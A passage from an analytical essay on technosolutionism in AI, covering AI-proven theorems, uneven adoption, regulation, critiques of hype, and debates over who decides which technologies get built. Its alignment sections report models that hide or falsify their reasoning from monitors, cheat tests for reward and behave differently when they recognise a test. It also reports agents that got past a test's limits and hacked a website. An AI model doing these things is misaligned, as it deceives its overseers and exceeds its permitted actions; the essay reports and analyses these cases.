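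Some of the results surprised experts. Many computer scientists expected that an ideal method could multiply two large n-by-n tables of numbers in about n² steps. *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (Andreas Maier, November 2026) reports that an OpenAI model proved the best possible figure is about n^2.25. Such work is becoming routine. The computer scientists Khanna, Putterman and Song used a commercially available model to settle a decades-old question about the cheapest way to connect a network. Scott Aaronson's *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (November 2026) quotes their statement that the main ideas were "entirely generated by AI".

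Critics who doubted that language models could do such things were wrong. Rehak wrote in 2025 that these models only recombine the texts they learned from and can only mimic. But when a model proved a theorem, no one had written that proof for it to copy, though people can still argue about whether the model understands it.

These successes have two things in common that most social problems lack. One is an answer that people or software can check. Programs called proof checkers can verify, line by line, that each step of a proof follows from the earlier ones. OpenAI withdrew three of its manuscripts a day after releasing them because they contained a sign error, as Retraction Watch (October 2026) reported in *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*. By contrast, Wisconsin used its dropout predictions for 11 years, and researchers still can't say whether they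 helped anyone. Fast checking also helps developers train the models, because a model can attempt a problem thousands of times and learn from each result. Nobody can try a welfare reform thousands of times, which is part of the difference Nelson saw between the moon and the ghetto.

The other common feature is that nobody is working against the solution. Proving a theorem about primes doesn't change the primes or take away an official's income. Corrupt officials, however, respond to attempts to stop them. The economist Benjamin Olken (2007) studied road-building in over 600 Indonesian villages. Some villages were told that government auditors would certainly inspect their project, when the usual chance was 4%. In those villages, the share of money that went missing fell by about 8 percentage points, but officials also gave more of the jobs to their relatives.

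Olken's result partly supports the optimists, since auditing worked and AI might do much of the paperwork for every village at almost no cost. But someone would still have to prosecute the offenders, and officials could find new ways to steal. AI can succeed against opponents, and has beaten the best human players at chess and Go, but those games have fixed rules and everyone agrees on who has won, whereas a politician who dislikes an audit can cut the auditor's budget.

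Even in research, AI does better where the answers are easy to check. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, describe a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with verifiable answers and on open-ended ones. They cite a July 2026 test in which agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks by themselves, tried to do open-ended AI research and write papers about it. Expert reviewers rejected the papers. The test was small and models have improved since, so the result is better evidence that progress is slower on open-ended tasks than that it will stop there.

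### From a solution to its use

Any mathematician can use a theorem once it is known, but a solution to a social problem has to be carried out by organisations, which are adopting AI unevenly. According to Census Bureau figures in *Fortune*'s *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (December 2026), a quarter of American businesses use AI, and the share is above 60% in computing and publishing. Gallup's *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (November 2026) found that 53% of employees use AI at work at least a few times a year but only 16% use it daily. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* (August 2026) found that the share of companies reporting any effect from AI on operating profit was unchanged at 37%.

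The profit figure is weaker evidence than critics often suppose. Competition may force companies to pass their savings on to customers, and a school or a charity has no profit to increase. But the surveyed companies have money, technical staff and strong reasons to profit from AI. If most of them have yet to see an effect on profit, an understaffed housing office will probably not find it easier to benefit from AI.

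A solution can also work in testing and fail in practice. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, describes a tool that many American hospitals used to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It looked accurate in the company's own tests, but in a real hospital it missed two-thirds of cases and gave doctors many false alarms. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so it sometimes predicted what the doctor already suspected. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that in fields where mistakes are dangerous, the use of AI lags decades behind its invention.

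In 2025 the AI Now Institute reviewed AI in education, agriculture, immigration, healthcare and government services. It concluded that developers overstate the benefits, that AI often displaces people who understand a problem, and that institutions use it to disguise budget cuts. One example is a tool doctors use to transcribe conversations with patients, which often invented whole passages during silences.

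The point about budget cuts matters most here because it concerns solutions that institutions adopt too readily. In 2013, Michigan's unemployment agency began using automated software to detect fraud and cut its staff. The software decided thousands of cases without human involvement. The state later reviewed about 22,000 of them and found that 93% of the accusations were wrong. The software followed fixed rules and was far cruder than today's AI, but the agency adopted it quickly because it solved the agency's staff shortage, even though it harmed unemployed people.

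AI Now was looking for failures, so its review can't show how common they are, and the Swedish mammography trial is a well-documented success. Some of its technical criticism is also out of date. It wrote that research often finds AI failing at "even basic tasks", which no longer describes the best models well. However, the complaint about cuts still applies to better models. More accurate software would have accused fewer innocent people in Michigan, but an agency under orders to save money could still have set it to reject every doubtful claim.

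### Give it time, and give it hands

The builders agree that adoption takes time. Altman wrote in 2025 that the world never changes all at once. In *Built for broad benefit* (2026), Altman and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, compare AI to electricity arriving in a rural American town in the 1920s, and admit that electricity's benefits reached people slowly and unevenly. They also say that turning AI's abilities into usable tools is a bigger task than creating the abilities.

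Their example supports the critics too. By 1935 the technology had worked for half a century, but only about one American farm in ten had mains electricity, because power companies saw little profit in running lines to scattered houses. That year the Roosevelt administration set up an agency to lend money for rural lines, mostly to farmer-owned cooperatives. By the mid-1950s more than nine farms in ten were connected.

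A more ambitious reply is that AI will carry out solutions as well as find them. Amodei says he means a "virtual biologist" that designs experiments, runs them through robots and directs human assistants, rather than software that analyses data. In early 2025 Altman asked readers to imagine a million AI agents working as junior software engineers, each able to handle tasks of up to a couple of days. Models now often finish software jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more, so his forecast about task length has held up well.

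Agents could help with some social problems this way. About one in five Americans who qualify for the earned income tax credit, a payment to low-paid workers, doesn't claim it, partly because the forms are confusing. Amodei proposes an AI that would get people everything the government owes them. Just as ChatGPT helped Loren Cole with his parking charge, an agent that filled in the forms would get money to poor families without any new law, because the legislature has already approved the payment.

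The same agent has nothing to carry out when people disagree about the goal. Amodei says that a well-designed AI would not break laws to get past human obstacles, and that governments should not hand over their economic policy to it. Altman and Pachocki say that people will still decide what is worth doing. If AI companies keep those promises, AI cannot settle the argument over the child tax credit, however capable it becomes. At most it could help the two sides find common ground, as Amodei hopes, though he admits his ideas about this are vague.

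In August 2026 OpenAI launched a blog by a team that studies how society should adapt to AI. In its first post, *Introducing Intelligence Age*, Ball (2026) asks how "free society" should be "restructured" to accommodate AI while protecting individual rights. He was giving his own views, not the company's. The question is sensible, but asking it concedes that institutions have to change before AI can do much of what its builders promise.

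### Taking both the technology and the obstacles seriously

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan call advanced AI transformative and expect its abilities to keep improving quickly, but they expect the speed of human and organisational change to set the pace of its effects. They think people who believe that superintelligence will remove every obstacle ignore organisations and laws. They also criticise people who want technology to fit existing institutions for treating those institutions as if they should never change, and count resistance to self-driving cars that are safer than human drivers as one of this group's mistakes.

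Kapoor and colleagues use medicine as their main example. Enthusiasts say superintelligence will soon cure nearly all diseases. Sceptics answer that AI may speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials will still take years. Kapoor and colleagues think the sceptics are right about the trials but give up too early. They would also ask whether regulators could make trials faster without making them less safe, and what prevents researchers from doing more of the testing in computer simulations.

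Narayanan and Kapoor are a little unfair to Amodei, though, when they cite his forecast of a compressed century as an example of the view that superintelligence will sweep obstacles aside. He names the same obstacles, complains about the bureaucracy of clinical trials and suggests ways to improve the trials. Their real disagreement is about time, since Amodei thinks AI will find ways round most obstacles within five to ten years, while Narayanan and Kapoor speak of decades. The Covid vaccines, which reached the public within a year, show that regulators can move quickly when a product works very well and governments are desperate for it. A cure for a common cancer might meet the same conditions, but a new way to run a welfare office almost certainly would not.

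### Cancer or tutoring

In *Abundant Intelligence* (September 2025), Altman uses the argument to call for building more data centres. He writes that with 10 gigawatts of computing power, AI might work out how to cure cancer, or how to tutor every student on earth. If computing power is limited, he argues, we would have to choose between these, and "no one wants to make that choice, so let's go build." Altman compares these two uses of data centres with each other, but not with clinical trials or human tutors.

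OpenAI has put the cost of 10 gigawatts of data-centre capacity at about $500 billion, enough to fund the US National Cancer Institute for about 70 years at its spending of roughly $7 billion a year. A data centre can serve millions of customers while it also works on cancer, and its investors would not otherwise have given their money to the institute, so the comparison is too harsh. But AI companies also ask for public help. In its 2025 submission to the White House, Google began with AI's potential to revolutionise healthcare, then asked for more energy for data centres and a federal override of state AI laws, according to the AI Now Institute. AI Now accepts that AI can help cancer research but disputes that this help depends on letting the largest companies grow without restraint. It also points out that the administration hearing these requests was proposing to cut $4 billion from the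 National Institutes of Health, which fund much of America's cancer research.

A person can accept every prediction about AI's abilities and still not think AI should get priority for public money. Amodei says he usually writes about risks because market forces are already advancing AI and its benefits, so extra effort does more good elsewhere. By the same reasoning, governments could pay for what the market neglects. Amodei estimates that perhaps half of AI's medical benefits could reach the poorest countries within five to ten years of powerful AI, and only after a huge effort by health workers, donors and politicians.

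Better inventions also make that effort more valuable. If a nurse gives 1,000 children a vaccine that saves five of them, and AI then designs one that saves ten, each additional nurse will save twice as many lives. A government that expected a country of geniuses would have good reason to start training nurses now.

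## Whether AI safety, regulation and criticism share the same framing

AI companies promise to cure diseases, and they also warn that AI could escape human control. They pay researchers to prevent that, mainly through alignment, the work of making AI systems pursue the aims their developers or users intend. Some critics think alignment is solutionist too, because it treats the question of who holds power over AI as a problem of missing technology.

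In *The Politics Of Superintelligence* (December 2025), O'Sullivan argues that people who call alignment the central problem assume that superhuman AI will exist and that the difficulty is technical rather than political. He thinks the executives who warn of extinction gain from these warnings, because they can present themselves as the responsible people who will prevent extinction. Meanwhile, in his view, governments neglect warehouse workers whose handheld devices direct their movements, and moderators traumatized by filtering violent material.

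### Alignment as a missing technology

The safety technology does seem to be missing. De Zoete and Burnikell direct the AI Security Institute, a public body that tests advanced models. Their *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026) briefed the British government on the growing risks. The institute judges that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that nobody has reliable proof they will work on more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).

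Staff at the leading companies have similar doubts. For *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates, who said that researchers had found no technical means of controlling the most advanced models. Developers train these models partly by rewarding them for passing tests, and more capable models are better at cheating to earn the reward.

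Sarewitz and Nelson's rules help to judge how soon a solution might arrive. A good method of alignment would meet their first rule, because developers would build it into the model and it would be present wherever the model was used. The main obstacle is the second rule, that people can judge the results by clear criteria. According to Mills, some of the strongest models hide their reasoning from the people who monitor them, or write a false account of it. A model that behaves well in a test may be safe, or it may have recognised the test. Vaccine trials don't have this problem, because a vaccine does not work better for being in a trial. Under the third rule, there should be a standard technique to improve on. The closest to this has been reading the reasoning that models write out, but the newest models write out less of it.

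Alignment research is still worth funding, as Sarewitz and Nelson's advice on such problems implies. The solutionist mistake would be to count on its success, as climate modellers counted on carbon removal. A company makes this mistake if it trains a more dangerous model because it expects its researchers to learn to control the model in time.

Solving alignment would not settle who has power over AI. A perfectly aligned model would do what its developers or users wanted, so better alignment would make it more useful to a secret police force.

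### Five decoys

Vertesi, boyd and colleagues (2026) take this criticism much further in *Reckoning with the Political Economy of AI*. They argue that debates about AI's safety, regulation and even nature work as decoys that draw attention away from who funds, owns and profits from AI. They describe five decoys and compare them to a magician's misdirection, but add that the misdirection may be "intentional or not" and that well-meaning critics create some of the decoys themselves.

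The ontological decoy is the argument over what AI is, such as whether a chatbot understands anything. Vertesi and colleagues think it hides the movement of money. In 2023 many entrepreneurs, academics and charities had to present their work as advancing or criticising AI to get funding, and the vagueness of the term made this easier. Researchers could test the label's effect on funding by comparing grant applications from before and after ChatGPT. If similar projects took on the label "AI" and then received more money, the label was attracting funds. That would not show that arguments about definitions kept anybody from noticing. Definitions also matter because legislators cannot regulate AI without deciding which products the law covers.

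The inevitability decoy is the claim that AGI is coming whatever anyone does, which is supposed to hide decisions that people could make differently. If the future is fixed, a risky investment in data centres looks necessary, and a town's refusal of a site looks like only a temporary setback. Consulting the public can reinforce the decoy if officials ask how to introduce a system but never whether to. Researchers could test part of this by telling some voters that nobody can stop AI and others that its future depends on laws, then asking both groups whether they would support refusing a data centre.

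The disruption decoy is the debate about how many jobs AI will replace, which Vertesi and colleagues think hides ordinary cost-cutting and the growing power of a few companies. Payroll records would be a good test. If a bank dismissed 1,000 clerks, blamed AI, and within a year hired 900 people in a cheaper country for the same work, AI would be mostly an excuse. If the bank hired nobody and handled as many accounts as before, AI probably did replace the clerks, and the debate about jobs would concern a real effect.

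The safety decoy concerns alignment most directly. Vertesi and colleagues say that talk of human extinction makes AI companies look like the best people to prevent it, while they go on releasing products whose harms fall mainly on others. Part of this claim is that fear of a distant catastrophe distracts people from present harms. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three experiments in which 10,800 people saw news headlines about AI. Headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about present harms, which concerned them more throughout. This is evidence against the claim as it applies to the public. It is weaker evidence about ministers and research funders, who have limited time and money to divide.

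The regulatory decoy is the industry's request for rules. In May 2023 Sam Altman asked a Senate subcommittee for an agency that would license AI developers. Vertesi and colleagues think such requests hide the advantage that established companies gain when they help to write the law. If a licence cost $5 million a year, a start-up with $20 million in annual revenue would spend a quarter of it on the licence, while Anthropic would spend less than 0.01% of its revenue.

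Companies' responses to actual bills are one test of the thesis. In 2024 OpenAI opposed a Californian bill that would have required safety precautions for models costing more than $100 million to train. The bill spared small developers, so it would have burdened the same companies that a licence might protect, and OpenAI's opposition fits the thesis well. But Anthropic, which the bill would also have covered, decided after amendments that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs.

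Vertesi and colleagues would prefer higher taxes on capital gains, stronger antitrust enforcement and fewer tax loopholes for investors. They also approve of how the European Union's Digital Markets Act imposes duties on powerful "gatekeeper" companies instead of regulating a technology. They are much less impressed by the EU's AI Act.

### Three European texts

*How Brussels reproduces Silicon Valley technosolutionism* (Oleart and Flores Moleón, 2026) reached a similar verdict by comparing the "sociotechnical imaginaries" in three EU documents. These are widely shared visions of a desirable future that institutions keep alive and that people expect science and technology to achieve. Sheila Jasanoff and Sang-Hyun Kim introduced the term in 2009 in a comparison of nuclear power in the United States and South Korea. American officials saw their job as containing a dangerous technology, while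 South Korean officials saw the atom as a means of developing the nation.

Oleart and Flores Moleón read each text closely and coded passages under eight headings: the desired future, geopolitics, the values used as justification, who is responsible, whether AI is a problem or a solution, the policy areas involved, the risks, and what AI is for. They began with these headings but also looked for patterns outside them.

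| | Ethics guidelines (2019) | AI Act (2024) | General-purpose AI code (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Status** | Advice from an expert group | Binding law | Voluntary commitments |
| **Who is responsible** | Developers, executives, regulators and citizens | Mainly companies that supply or use AI | Companies that sign, supervised by the EU's AI Office |
| **How to handle risk** | Continuing ethical debate | Stricter rules for riskier uses | Test, document, and release if the remaining risk is acceptable |
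| **Environmental effects** | Part of the assessment | Largely missing, in their reading | Missing |

They found a gradual change from ethical discussion to paperwork. The expert group, which included industry representatives, had warned that no code could replace ethical reasoning. Under the 2025 code, a model counts as trustworthy once its developer has documented and tested it. All three texts presented AI as broadly beneficial once its risks are managed. Oleart and Flores Moleón conclude that the EU shares Silicon Valley's technosolutionism, and they call the AI Act's promise of "human-centric" AI a form of "political bullshit" because it avoids the question of which humans benefit.

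Their strongest evidence is that companies signing the code decide for themselves how much systemic risk is acceptable. This resembles a company choosing its own proxy for a social problem and judging its own results, although here the AI Office can object. They also point out that in a 2025 plan the European Commission expected the next generation of models to advance towards AGI, as the industry itself forecasts.

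The rest of the comparison is weaker. Oleart and Flores Moleón acknowledge that the three texts are "not exactly equivalent", and much of the difference may come from their purposes. An expert group can discuss what AI is for, whereas a code for model developers has to specify what they should do in practice. Oleart and Flores Moleón give no count of passages and no measure of agreement between coders, so readers cannot tell how typical the quotations are. They also find it significant that the AI Act does not name the large technology companies, but laws rarely name companies.

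Parts of the Act also contradict their reading. It requires developers of general-purpose models to record how much energy the models consume. It bans several uses of AI, including software that infers employees' emotions at work, except for medical or safety reasons. A solutionist would try to make that software more accurate, whereas the EU decided that employers should not have it. If classifying risks and requiring documents is enough to make a law solutionist, then most laws on food, aircraft and medicines are solutionist too.

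### Critics who repeat the sales pitch

Lee Vinsel, an American scholar of technology, coined the word "criti-hype" in 2021 for criticism that repeats sellers' claims about a technology but presents the promised effects as harmful. For example, a company might say that its AI tutor will replace teachers, and a critic might reply that this will be a disaster. Both assume that pupils will use the tutor, but the pupils in Tennessee mostly ignored theirs. *Start Where the Pain Is*, from Critical Studies of Education & Technology, summarises a later essay in which Vinsel complained that academics who denounce the harms of technology often study the latest invention, which few people use yet, instead of whatever is hurting people now.

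*Creating certainty where there is none* (Garibay-Petersen, Lorimer and Menzat, 2025) provides some evidence that opposing sides of the AI debate share assumptions. The researchers analysed 31 texts, mostly from the year after ChatGPT appeared: 13 by enthusiasts, ten by people who feared catastrophe, five by critics of both, and three that presented several views. They found that writers compared artificial with human intelligence, described AI as acting by itself while leaving out the people who build it, and spoke of the future in ways that left little room for democratic decisions.

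But people who share a premise can want opposite things done about it. One text in the sample, by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and colleagues, compares AI's abilities with human ones and argues that governments should be ready to license the most capable models and halt their development. Garibay-Petersen and colleagues chose short, prominent texts, which suits their interest in public debate but leaves out longer arguments about policy.

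The accusation of criti-hype also depends on the sellers' claims being false, because a critic who repeats a true claim is only reporting it. In 2021 a critic who feared that AI would break into computer systems by itself might have seemed to be advertising it. But in July 2026 several OpenAI agents got past the limits of a test and hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, according to the House of Commons' *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026).

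Hype is now a research subject of its own, and *Towards Mapping and Defining Critical Hype Studies* (Galanos, Belsunces Gonçalves and colleagues, 2026) sets out to define the field. Blix and Glimmer, in *Deflating "Hype" Won't Save Us*, think this attention is misplaced. To call AI "hype" is to say that the technology cannot do what its sellers promise. They argue that the important questions are about what powerful people use AI for, and that removing every false promise would solve hardly any of the problems.

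Blix and Glimmer's best example is wages. Suppose a translator charges $60 for a job that AI does badly for $5. A client who knows the AI is worse can still use it to bargain the translator down to $40. Blix and Glimmer compare the result to cheap furniture, which took over much of the market despite being worse than what it replaced. They think the claim that AI can replace workers sounds like a threat to workers and an advertisement to investors.

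They are less convincing about surveillance. They argue that the US State Department's use of AI to find foreign students whose visas it might cancel works partly because it makes mistakes, which make everyone fear being next. As evidence that officials don't mind mistakes, they cite Mahmoud Khalil. Agents came to arrest him over a student visa, learned that he was a permanent resident, and arrested him anyway. That is good evidence of the officials' attitude, but the officials didn't need AI to act that way. To show that the errors are useful to the department, researchers would need to find out whether it corrects errors that people point out.

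Exposing false promises can also prevent harm. Babylon won patients and public money partly through claims about its chatbot that doctors could check. Blix and Glimmer accept that people should challenge such claims, and admit that they don't know which words would work better than "hype". They also insist that language models inevitably produce bullshit, which is hard to reconcile with this year's mathematical proofs. Their argument about wages doesn't depend on that claim, because a more capable model gives the client an even stronger threat.

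### The reply from people who fear AI

People who work on AI safety can answer that a misaligned system would be dangerous under any owner. The Chernobyl reactor belonged to the Soviet state, and its control rods had a design flaw that could briefly increase the reaction when operators inserted them to stop it. The same flaw would have made a reactor owned by a cooperative dangerous too. Ownership and politics also mattered, because Soviet officials had known about the flaw and had not properly warned the operators. Better engineering and a more open government would each have reduced the danger.

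Technical work can be necessary but not sufficient. If a parliament nationalised an AI company and voted on what its models should do, the vote would achieve little unless engineers could make the models comply. Vertesi and colleagues are right that their proposed taxes would weaken investors, but a tax on capital gains would not stop a model from hiding its reasoning.

Many people who fear AI also call for political measures. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, an American campaign group, organised an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems. In 2025 it called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and the public strongly supports it. That year Eliezer Yudkowsky, whom Vertesi and colleagues name as a source of the fear of extinction, wrote a book with Nate Soares that calls for an international treaty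 to stop this work. Lawmakers who followed this advice would shut down the companies' most ambitious projects. O'Sullivan proposes that developers prove their systems safe before release and that treaties limit the most dangerous research, so his remedies overlap with those of people he criticises.

The doubts inside Anthropic and OpenAI are also political. Some of the people Mills spoke to think the problem of control can be fixed, while others want the companies to stop training new models. Several fear that executives will put profit before safety, which is a complaint about ownership. Altman publicly praised his chief scientist's proposal for industry-wide limits on development, and OpenAI said it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases.

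These accounts come mostly from anonymous sources and don't show what share of the staff agrees. A rumour that a company's model is too powerful to sell is also good publicity. But an unreleased model brings in no customers, and Anthropic needs many to pay for its computing.

Some insiders suggest that AI companies should keep their strongest models for internal use and release only the resulting products and discoveries. This might keep dangerous abilities away from criminals, but it would give a few companies sole control of the most capable AI. An Anthropic spokesperson raised a different objection: "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." The arrangement might be acceptable to people who worry only about misuse by the public. Critics who focus only on who owns AI might overlook the risk that the companies could not control the models either.

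The British government's proposal deals with control and accountability, but not ownership. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) describes a "Manchester Compact" that Andy Burnham wants the G20 countries to agree to during Britain's presidency in 2027. Under the compact, people must be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in. Developers must tell governments and the public about risks and report incidents quickly. Independent experts must be able to check how developers manage the risks. The public must also be confident that AI is a force for good, a requirement too vague to enforce.

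The requirement that people can always step in depends on technology that the AI Security Institute thinks may not work for stronger systems. A government could meet the requirements on reporting and inspection now, by passing laws and hiring inspectors. None of the four requirements limits how large an AI company may grow or who may own it. Burnham discussed the risks with Dario Amodei and Demis Hassabis two days before announcing the plan, which Vertesi and colleagues might count as a sign of a regulatory decoy. But Burnham says elected governments must shape AI's future, and inspectors who could stop a release would have real power over the companies. Nobody has yet agreed on a text that would settle whether the plan is a decoy.

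### Could the decoy thesis be shown false?

In its strongest form, the thesis cannot be tested, because no event could count against it if praise, criticism, regulation and competition all strengthen the industry. Vertesi and colleagues call biased algorithms and suicides that chatbots encouraged reprehensible harms, but argue that the industry benefits even when critics work on them. They also say that it can absorb challenges from open-source developers and new competitors. Their own paper criticizes AI, so by this reasoning it would strengthen the industry too. They would reply that criticism of funding and ownership is different, but they would then need evidence that it weakens the companies.

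A more modest claim, that attention to safety reduces attention to ownership, could be false. The parliamentary letter about the escaped agents and the Hugging Face hack is a small counterexample. Chi Onwurah, who chairs the House of Commons science committee, asked the AI minister whether voluntary commitments from developers were still enough. In the same letter, she objected to Matt Clifford taking a lobbying role at Anthropic while chairing ARIA, a public agency that funds research.

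One letter proves little, but researchers could count speeches about AI in several parliaments before and after the hack. The hack had nothing to do with debates about ownership, so this would be a fairly clean test. Suppose that members gave 100 speeches about AI in the month before, 20 of them about who owns or profits from it, and 300 in the month after, 40 of them about ownership. Ownership's share would have fallen from 20% to about 13%, but the number of speeches about it would have doubled. Critics who looked only at the share would conclude that safety had distracted from ownership, when it had brought ownership more attention. If the number had instead fallen to ten, the thesis that safety is a distraction would have some support. Even then, the result would show only what politicians were paying attention to, and the models could be just as dangerous.

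## Who should decide which technologies are built

Critics who think investors and AI executives have too much say over technology need to say who should decide instead. Evgeny Morozov and the economist Aaron Benanav, both on the left, argued about this in late 2025 and early 2026. Their proposals should be judged the way critics judge those of engineers, by whether they describe the problem correctly, whether the remedy would work, and what it would displace.

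### Morozov against Benanav

In *Socialism After AI*, published in The Ideas Letter, Morozov criticizes socialists for treating technology as neutral equipment that a better government could redirect. He argues that a language model already embodies choices that companies made for commercial reasons. For example, they gave it a chat window, which makes it feel like a companion and encourages people to grow attached to it. A government that took over the model would inherit those choices. Morozov also thinks people cannot settle in advance what AI is for, because using it changes what they want. Nobody voted to make talking to chatbots part of daily life, and teachers are still working out what counts as cheating for pupils who already use chatbots.

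His main target was Benanav, who has designed an economy with two currencies. People would receive credits to spend on themselves, while firms would trade in points that nobody could turn into personal wealth or save up for expansion. On each industry's Investment Board, elected representatives of workers, consumers and the wider society would sit with technical experts and choose which large projects to fund. An open database would help them compare the likely effects of each choice on, say, emissions or working hours.

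Morozov predicted that such boards would reduce values to a checklist for developers. AI might be fair, private and energy-efficient by every official measure, yet people would still feel that they had no say in its design. He prefers many experiments by cities, cooperatives and political movements. For instance, a city could train an open model on public documents and use it in clinics and housing offices under rules that residents set.

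In *A Real Political Economy of Technology*, published in The Ideas Letter, Benanav replied that Morozov never says who would divide limited money among these experiments, or between AI and other needs such as green energy. Under Benanav's own system, a school could try out existing AI tools without asking anyone. But if a district wanted its own AI application, with the hardware and staff to run it, the project might take 20 to 30 million points. If the education board had 100 million points to invest that year, that would be up to 30% of its budget, and other schools' projects would have to wait. Benanav also denies that AI is unusual in changing what people value. Having a child or moving abroad does the same, and people still have to decide whether to do it.

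Two of Benanav's factual claims have not held up. He wrote that companies kept announcing AI agents without delivering them, but agents now often finish long software jobs. He also wrote that AI costs were not falling rapidly, as those of solar panels and batteries have, although the price of a given level of AI ability has dropped steeply. This weakens his case for putting green energy ahead of AI, but a government with cheap, capable AI would still have to choose how much to spend on it. His mistakes also suggest that an Investment Board would need to revise its decisions quickly.

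Morozov answered Benanav in *The Socialist Charcuterie Board*. He said he had never opposed collective decisions, since he had called for institutions to support experiments "at scale, with real resources". He conceded that Benanav wanted blueprints and had received a "mood board", but objected that Benanav cannot explain why anyone would fight for Investment Boards. Companies win people over by making them feel they can make something new today, as when an amateur uses an AI tool to write a program. Morozov suspects most people would choose colonising Mars over holding meetings about which lights to switch off.

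Benanav has the stronger argument about money. Adding "with real resources" to a proposal leaves open where the resources would come from and who would lose them. Morozov's complaint about motivation is also fair, since elected boards need people who will run for seats, vote and attend meetings. But his alternative comes close to the solutionism he is known for criticizing. He suggests that AI under collective control, in schools, clinics and workplaces, could do for socialism what the market does for capitalism, by giving people a way to experiment and create. This treats socialism's lack of appeal as partly a lack of the right technology, and he offers no evidence that the technology would make socialism more appealing.

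The literary scholar Leif Weatherby, also writing in The Ideas Letter, thinks both men overlook the people who decide now. He argues that chief executives and company boards mostly turn data into decisions, and that their work is AI's natural target because AI does this more and more efficiently. Morozov replied that he would believe this when an AI persuaded the rulers of Saudi Arabia to write it a billion-dollar cheque. In his view, such executives mostly sell a story to investors.

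Nobody has tried Benanav's system. *Beyond capitalism* (Benanav, 2026), a report for the research organisation Autonomy, proposes reaching it through a sequence of major reforms, each of which would shift power and make the next one possible. This has an advantage over changing everything at once, because voters could judge the early reforms before adopting later ones.

### Apertus, a public model

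Switzerland has built something closer to what Morozov has in mind. In September 2025 two federal universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL, and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre released Apertus, a language model whose training data, code and methods anyone can inspect. In Swissinfo's *Is Swiss AI a powerhouse for democracy?*, the security expert Bruce Schneier praises it as a platform that anybody can build on.

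Apertus is part of a larger programme. According to the EPFL AI Center's *Swiss AI Initiative*, the programme started with over 10 million GPU hours (one GPU hour is an hour's use of one AI chip) and has 20 million Swiss francs from the body that groups the federal universities and research institutes. If a GPU hour costs $2, the two together are worth about $45 million. Anthropic's computing commitments are some 20,000 times larger, and the Swiss programme also funds other models and research.

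The Swiss National AI Institute, set up by the two universities, runs the programme. Two EPFL professors and an ETH researcher lead the work on Apertus. Scientists can apply for computing time, but a team seeking a large grant must include a key member from the federal institutions. Apertus is publicly owned and open, but its governance is much less public. Swiss voters elect the parliament that funds the universities, but residents do not set the model's rules in the way Morozov imagined, and no elected board weighed the project against insulating schools.

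CSCS (2026) lists uses of Apertus. The canton of Ticino translates government documents with it, a Basel news site uses it to search years of parliamentary transcripts, and medical researchers have built on it. Ticino had a real and specific need. EPFL's *Apertus powers in-house AI translation for Ticino* explains that the canton works in Italian in a mostly German- and French-speaking country and that many of its documents are confidential, so it wanted a tool that ran on its own computers. CSCS gives no figures for the accuracy of the translations or the money saved.

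Ibrahim (2026), in *One year on, has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?*, reports that Apertus has had more than four million downloads but struggles to compete because it is weak on key tasks. Some early users called it "unusable". Downloads are a poor measure of success, because one copy may serve a whole canton and another may never run. According to Anchisi (2026), in *Apertus partners with Proton's Lumo AI assistant*, the developers first got direct feedback from everyday use in September 2026, a year after the launch, when the Swiss company Proton added the model to its AI assistant. That is late for designers who want people's experience to shape a technology.

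Public ownership didn't remove every fault of commercial AI. Ibrahim (2025), in *Swiss AI shows bias despite transparency efforts*, found that Apertus reproduces biases present in the large commercial systems. Public AI, a non-profit that offers the public free software and access to Apertus, lists Amazon's cloud business and the chip maker Intel among its partners. Imanol Schlag, one of the leaders of the Apertus project, says the model is not meant to compete with the most advanced private ones. It has been a modest success as a trustworthy tool for offices like Ticino's, but it gives the public no say over what the largest companies build.

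### Jasanoff's four questions

Funding is only one part of the decision, because a well-funded public body can also misdescribe a problem. In *Technologies of Humility*, Jasanoff (2003) proposes four questions about any project that would change society: what its purpose is, whom it might harm, whom it would benefit, and how anyone could find out. She contrasts this approach with "technologies of hubris", her name for risk assessment, cost-benefit analysis and other predictive methods. These methods measure known dangers well but tend to miss those outside their assumptions. For example, regulators have refined their tests of single chemicals for decades, although people are exposed to many at once.

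Jasanoff wants citizens involved early enough to discuss what a technology is for. She doesn't think inviting them to take part is enough, because they may lack the time or knowledge, officials may consult them only after dropping the alternatives, and more openness can make a dispute worse. In 1998 a small American company patented a way to make crops produce sterile seed, so that farmers could not save seed for the next year. When rumours spread that Monsanto would buy the company, an activist group named the invention the "Terminator" and campaigned against it until Monsanto backed down. Jasanoff sees this as the public assessing a technology because official bodies had failed to. But no one had elected the activists, and sterile seed might have helped keep modified crops from spreading.

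British research councils asked questions much like hers in 2011. They were funding SPICE, a solar geoengineering project whose scientists wanted to test equipment by spraying a little water from a hose attached to a balloon a kilometre above an airfield. A review panel accepted that the test was safe and legal, but told the team to explain it better, consider how others might use the results, and find out what the public thought. The councils postponed the test. In 2012 the project's leader, Matthew Watson, cancelled it, citing the lack of rules for such experiments and a patent application by people connected with the project.

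The test would have passed an ordinary risk assessment, because a little water is harmless. The objections were about its purpose and benefit, which such an assessment leaves out. It is harder to say whether the cancellation did any good, since it also left governments knowing less about a technique that somebody may use anyway. Jasanoff called her four ideas "pebbles thrown into a pond" and said their force was untested.

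### Choosing not to build

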